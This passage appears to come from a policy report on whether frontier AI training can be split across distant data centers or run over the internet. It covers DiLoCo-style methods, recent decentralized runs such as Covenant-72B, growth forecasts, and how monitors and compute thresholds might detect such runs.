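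Electricity is the main reason to use several sites anyway. The best location on Epoch AI's list has 779 MW to spare, and requests to connect more than 200 MW to the American grid take over 55 months to process. Utilities may also hesitate to build power lines for one huge customer that could go bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore expects single sites of up to about a gigawatt to remain normal, while clusters above 10 gigawatts would combine several sites.

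Companies rarely train frontier models across distant sites, but they want to train quickly and have no reason to hide. A government that wanted to avoid attention might accept the extra cost and trouble much sooner, so the rarity of such runs among companies is weak evidence of what that government would do.

### What a monitor could still see

A monitor who looked only for a 10-gigawatt site, or even for sites above 1 gigawatt, would miss all the sites in Epoch AI's run. They average about 440 MW. But the smallest would draw about 300 MW, roughly 30 times the level at which satellite images become useful for finding data centers. It would hold about 110,000 GPUs, equivalent to 275,000 H100s, well above the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. Epoch AI's list also includes two pairs of power plants whose coordinates are within about a kilometer of each other, so a satellite would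 show 21 locations rather than 23.

Prometheus is another example. Epoch AI describes it as a patchwork of tents, rented halls and ordinary data center buildings along the full length of a business park, and estimates from the outside that it has 471 MW of IT power. Knowing which large sites work together is therefore harder for a monitor than finding them. If any group of sites might be linked, the relevant figure is their combined capacity, much as several small enrichment plants could have mattered more than Fordow alone.

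This is less reassuring for smaller runs, which would still matter under a fixed limit on training compute. Running at 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in a little under five months. They would need about 100 MW in total, so if their owner divided them among five sites, each site would look like a fairly ordinary data center.

Dedicated fiber between sites is a new sign to look for, and its construction can be conspicuous. When Meta combined five neighboring data centers into a cluster of 129,000 H100s, it dug new trenches for the cables, according to Converge Digest. In Epoch AI's scenario, each link would contain about 120 pairs of fibers, and each site would need about 240 large switches. Suppliers might notice orders of this size even if nobody noticed the digging.

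Serving a model could not easily explain that much capacity. At the rate that Scher and Thiergart assumed for Llama 3.1 405B, a site with 110,000 GPUs would send and receive less than 1 gigabit of text per second. Newer chips can serve more users, and images and video take more bandwidth, but 6 petabits per second is millions of times that text rate. A cloud company might still want fast links to copy stored data or move jobs between sites. Microsoft says it built its network partly to shift many kinds of AI work to wherever chips were free.

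The absence of new trenches is much weaker evidence. Microsoft bought some of its fiber years ago and repurposed it, and Kryś and colleagues point to the vast amount of unused "dark" fiber already in the ground in the United States. Today's models also need far less capacity than Epoch AI's hypothetical model. WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) advertises a link that carries 136 terabits per second over 83 km of dark fiber between two data centers. That link could send the gradient of a model with 2 trillion parameters, about the size of the largest version of Llama 4, in a quarter of a second. At the capacity Epoch AI assumes for each pair of fibers, the link would need only three pairs, and a standard cable has 144.

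Inspectors could learn much more from the fiber if they had access to the sites. The equipment at each end determines how much data a fiber can carry, so they could work out a link's capacity by counting transceivers. They could also measure its traffic at the few points where cables leave the site, without reading any of the data. In Epoch AI's scenario, each link would carry about a petabit in each direction every five seconds for 100 days, which would be hard to mistake for backups.

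Electricity use might provide a second check, because sites training the same model have to pause and resume together. If the power demand of two distant data centers rose and fell in step for weeks, they would very probably be running the same job. As with a single site, operators could remove most of this evidence by smoothing their power use.

Finally, inspectors who find a very fast link at a declared site can ask what is at the other end. If the owner has not declared a data center there, following the cable may lead them to one they had not found in overhead imagery.

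## Can frontier training run over ordinary internet links?

Chips need dedicated fiber only if they exchange full gradients at every step. A typical home internet connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that at that speed, exchanging the gradients of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. Training would need 235,000 such exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years. Low-communication training avoids this delay by letting groups of chips exchange updates rarely or in compressed form. Start-ups and volunteers have used it to train models with up to 72 billion parameters over the internet, though with only about a thousandth of the compute that went into Grok 4.

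### Training apart and combining the results

Most later work builds on DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication), a Google DeepMind method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues described in *DiLoCo* (2023). Each group of chips starts with a full copy of the model and its own share of the data, and trains its copy alone for many "inner steps". The software then takes an "outer step", in which it averages the changes in all the copies since their common starting point and applies that average to the starting point. Every group continues from the resulting model.

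If there are *M* groups, θ_old is the starting point and θ_m is group *m*'s copy after its inner steps, then

Δ = (1/*M*) × the sum over all groups of (θ_old − θ_m)

θ_new = OuterOpt(θ_old, Δ)

OuterOpt is the rule for applying the average change. Subtracting Δ from θ_old would give the average of all the copies, but Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the earlier changes into each new one.

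Groups that exchange updates every 500 steps instead of every step send 500 times less data. In the original experiments, eight groups did this and produced a model about as good as one from ordinary synchronized training. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so each group computes gradients for a different model, and averaging can lose some of what each copy has learned.

DiLoCo also leaves the size of each exchange unchanged. Every group still has to send an update as large as the model, and its chips sit idle until the exchange is over.

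### Smaller exchanges and less waiting

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addressed both problems. It divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, so the links never carry the whole update at once. The chips keep training while a fragment is in transit. The method also rounds each number in the update to 4 bits instead of the usual 32.

With overlapping, each group has moved on from the version it sent by the time the combined fragment arrives. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) notes that model quality therefore falls if the overlap lasts more than about five steps. In its own experiments, which used overlapping without dividing the model into fragments, training failed completely after 500 to 900 steps. The techniques therefore depend on each other, and a developer cannot assume that their savings will multiply.

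Updates can also be made smaller by leaving most of the numbers out. The software behind Covenant-72B, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Covenant-72B*, splits each update into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each one takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position. The compression compared with sending everything at 32 bits is

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146

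Each group stores what it left out and adds it to later updates, so small changes that persist are eventually sent. The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, so they sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had exchanged 32-bit gradients at every step. Compared with the 16-bit gradients in Scher and Thiergart's calculation, the reduction is about 2,200-fold. Their hypothetical factor of 10,000 therefore seems plausible, although this run achieved only about a fifth of it.

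Google's most recent version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), lets each group train at its own speed without waiting for the others. Each group sends fragments to a central program, which combines whatever has arrived and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If one group's chips fail, the others keep training. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips and frequent failures, eight such groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary synchronized training that could continue on the surviving chips.

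Combining updates too soon made the models worse. Google tested this on two generations of chips that ran at different speeds. When the program accepted an update as soon as one group had sent it, the average score on image tests was 25.7, compared with 37.6 when it waited for all eight groups. A short grace period for slower groups brought the score back to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Google says is relatively achievable with data centers' existing internet connections. That is dozens of times faster than a home connection, but around a millionth of the capacity that Epoch AI assumed for each link in its 10-gigawatt network.

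### How much quality is lost?

Epoch AI estimates that training with eight groups instead of one takes about 1.5 times as much compute to produce an equally good model. The estimate comes from results in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025).

Google's later experiments seem to contradict this. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained by eight groups on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for standard training. On image tests it scored 58.8, against 58.7. The results were also close for models with up to 9 billion parameters. Google reports that its method compares better with standard training as models grow.

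Both findings could be right, because these tests are probably too coarse to detect a 1.5-fold difference in compute. Standard training scored from 69.7 to 70.1, depending on how many chip failures Google simulated. After further training, the eight-group model scored lower than the standard one on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and much higher on a mathematics test (35.4 against 23.8), which looks more like noise than a real difference in quality. Google's paper acknowledges a contrary result from 2025, in which another team's version of DiLoCo did worse than standard training from the start.

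A frontier run over the internet might need far more than eight groups. Epoch AI extrapolates by assuming that every eightfold increase in the number of groups costs another factor of 1.5. Since 10,000 is about 8 to the power of 4.43, the loss would be

1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

A network of 10,000 groups would then need about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to match what Grok 4 achieved with 5 × 10²⁶.

This estimate extrapolates to more than a thousand times as many groups as in the data behind it. Google also tried up to 16 groups for part of a run and found no clear loss, but that is still a small number. The true loss at 10,000 groups could well be higher. If the developer keeps the batch size fixed, each group has very little data to learn from at each step. If the batch grows with the number of groups, it will eventually pass the size at which more data per step stops helping. The factor of six is a rough guess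 that the loss would be substantial but not prohibitive.

### The largest runs so far

The table compares four training runs conducted over the internet with two others. Where the sources give no figure for compute, it is calculated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Links between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
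| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Internet |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Internet |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Internet |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Internet |
| Marin (November 2026) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Data center network |
| Grok 4 (2025) | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ | Data center network |

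The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in 14 places, using DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit updates. According to Lidin and colleagues, the chips trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 8.3 minutes exchanging updates, so they were training 82% of the time. INTELLECT-1 answered 32.7% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama 2 7B, a smaller Meta model trained with about 40% more compute, got 41.7%.

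Consilience shows why a run shouldn't be judged by its compute alone. It used almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but the version that Lidin and colleagues tested scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing on a test with four choices per question.

Covenant-72B was much more successful. Anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join, and participants earned rewards through a blockchain. A validator program checked the updates, partly by testing whether each one improved the model on a small sample of data, and chose up to 20 for each round. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly better than Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained with almost twice as much compute, but it did worse than Meta's model on several other tests. Lidin and colleagues say the comparison is not fully controlled,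 and Covenant-72B probably benefited from better training data than Meta had in 2023. The result shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model of this size, but it doesn't show how much worse the model was than if it had been trained in a data center.

The run's efficiency is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of training followed by 70 seconds of communication, which means the chips were training 94.5% of the time. They say each participant could download at most 500 megabits per second. But by their own compression figures, each update was about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 19 of them at that speed would take around ten minutes. The 70 seconds would make more sense if the limit applied to each of a participant's eight chips, but then the run needed considerably faster connections than the paper implies. Also,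 an average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round but the validator used only 16.9, so almost a third of the submitted work did not go into the model.

Participants in Covenant-72B each needed enough expensive hardware to hold the entire model. *Agora* (2026) describes how the start-up Pluralis avoided this requirement when training Pluralis-8B. Pluralis used pipeline parallelism over the internet, so each machine held only some of the model's layers, and compressed the data passing between layers about a hundredfold. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained the model on 500 billion tokens. Throughout training, the model's accuracy in predicting text stayed close to that of a comparable centralized run. The method may become more practical as models get wider, because the arithmetic within a layer grows with the square of its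 width, while the data passed to the next layer grows only in proportion to the width.

Even these runs fall far short of what a modest cluster can do. On 5 November 2026, the Marin project, which began at Stanford University, finished pre-training a model on 18 trillion tokens, according to *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026). The project used 11 of Nvidia's NVL72 systems, or 792 chips, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The run on these tightly linked chips used about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

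### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Reinforcement learning works better over slow links than pre-training does, because separate machines can generate attempts independently. In the asynchronous form that Epoch AI describes, the machines often use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, so they can keep working while a newer version downloads.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and combined attempts from more than 800 nodes. Generating the attempts took about four times as much compute as updating the model, partly because the software discarded batches of attempts that the model could not learn from.

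This shows that hundreds of scattered machines can take part in reinforcement learning, but it is weak evidence that such training produces a useful model. Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than the model it started from, though they add that the cause might be a general problem with reinforcement learning rather than the scattered machines. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, on a larger scale but in a centralized cluster.

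### Will internet runs catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that training runs over the internet would not match the size of frontier runs this decade, but it did not expect bandwidth to be the main obstacle. It calculated that, with stronger compression, INTELLECT-1's connections could have supported a model eight times as large. Because larger models also need more data, training it properly would take about 64 times as much compute. Overlapping communication with training could raise that by another factor of four, to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

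Covenant-72B suggests that the obstacle is the number of chips in the network. The connections allowed a model with seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1, but there were too few chips to train it on correspondingly more data. Its developers used about the same amount of data, so the compute grew only eightfold.

The forecast depends on growth rates. Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. The gap was therefore shrinking by a factor of four each year. The time needed to close it is

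years = log(gap) ÷ log(growth of internet runs ÷ growth of frontier runs)

By this calculation, a 1,000-fold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half, which would mean internet runs catch up in 2031. The answer depends heavily on how fast internet runs grow.

| Yearly growth of internet runs | Time to close a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5 years |
| 14-fold | 6.7 years |
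| 10-fold | 10 years |
| 5-fold | Never |

Growth of 600,000-fold over five full years would be 14-fold a year rather than 20-fold. Recent growth has been slower still, at roughly fivefold a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which appeared about 15 months earlier. If growth had been 20-fold a year, the largest internet run of March 2026 would have been about the size of Marin. On this evidence, internet runs have stopped gaining on the frontier, but two runs are not enough to establish a new trend, and one rich participant could change it.

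Epoch AI also asked how much computing power an open network could attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at its peak. At that speed, 100 days would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 44 times Covenant-72B's compute. Kryś and colleagues warn against a direct comparison, because simulating proteins is very different from training a model. Bitcoin is a more generous comparison. Its miners, who are paid, have built about $30 billion worth of equipment. The same money would buy an AI data center of about one gigawatt, enough for a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

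From these examples, Epoch AI concluded that internet runs could grow by a factor of 50 to 5,000 and keep growing rapidly for another three to six years. These ranges are inconsistent, because at 20-fold growth a year, runs would grow by a factor of 50 in 1.3 years and 5,000 in 2.8 years. After 2.8 years, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would have reached almost 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 16 times the run that Bitcoin-scale spending could support. The shorter timeline strengthens Epoch AI's main conclusion, because internet runs would reach their maximum size before catching up with frontier runs.

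Internet-trained models may still be closer to the frontier in ability than in compute. Frontier runs probably passed the compute used for Covenant-72B around 2021, but Covenant-72B performs about as well as a good open model from 2023, because anyone can use better data and methods. Epoch AI also expects internet-trained models not to trail very far behind.

The forecast applies to open networks that have to attract volunteers or investors. A government or large company that already owned millions of chips would not need to attract them, so the forecast is of little use in judging what such an owner could do. The owner's main difficulties would be the engineering and the loss of quality, and no published run has tested either near frontier scale.

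### Do compute thresholds still work?

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, argues that splitting training across many data centers undermines rules based on compute thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, he considers proposals to require data centers to verify the identity of customers who rent enough compute to train a large model. Such a rule assumes that the operator of a single data center can recognize a large run. If a developer divides the run among many data centers, each one's share may be too small for the rule to apply. Ball is not very worried that leading companies would do this, but he thinks somebody else might. He also expects the methods to improve, because large companies, start-ups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit from them.

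This is a good objection to thresholds for individual data centers. It is a weaker objection to the EU AI Act and SB 53, which apply however a developer distributes a run, though regulators may find a distributed run harder to detect.

Ball's more general objection to both kinds of rule is that computing gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold covers more small developers over time. Raising the threshold does not solve the problem, because developers also learn to get the same abilities from less compute. He notes that 18 months after GPT-4 came out, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on some important tests.

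Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, think the fears about decentralized training are overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they say that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for a frontier run, even if they combine several sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud providers already know which customers rent large amounts of compute, and could share that information to notice customers who use several providers. The article adds that the separate data centers would still be large, and that connecting them would require conspicuous fiber construction.

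The argument from ownership still holds. Kryś and colleagues make a similar point, that low-communication training changes how a developer can use chips but does not reduce the number needed. If anything, the loss of quality increases it. The argument from fiber is weaker now that Google has trained a model between regions over connections of a few gigabits per second. That model was tiny by frontier standards, but neither its links nor Covenant-72B's would have required laying new fiber.

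The same article quotes Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, as saying that the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training on a network of ordinary computers. Epoch AI was more optimistic about the technology in a later analysis, and the training runs of 2026 support that view up to about a thousandth of frontier scale. Erdil was less certain about reinforcement learning, which Transformer treats as the main reason scattered training could become a bigger problem for governments.

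For open networks, finding the run may be easier than deciding who is responsible for it. Covenant-72B's developers published the model, and its blockchain publicly recorded participants' identifiers. But a law that puts duties on "the developer" is a poor fit for a project with dozens of changing contributors. Kryś and colleagues also worry that nobody could shut down a fully decentralized run, although they found that no training system was fully decentralized yet. Covenant-72B was not either, because it relied on a validator to select updates and on one company's storage service to distribute them.

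In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) accepts that training spread across sites could weaken rules that depend on finding large clusters. The recommended countermeasures include chip tracking, whistleblowing, forensic accounting, and thresholds for a cluster's memory and compute.

How urgent this is depends on whether a rule uses a threshold that rises with the frontier or a fixed amount of compute. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the largest internet runs keep growing fivefold a year, one will cross that threshold in early 2028. If growth returns to 20-fold a year, one could cross it in spring 2027. In either case, the law would apply to the run even though it would not be a frontier run by then.
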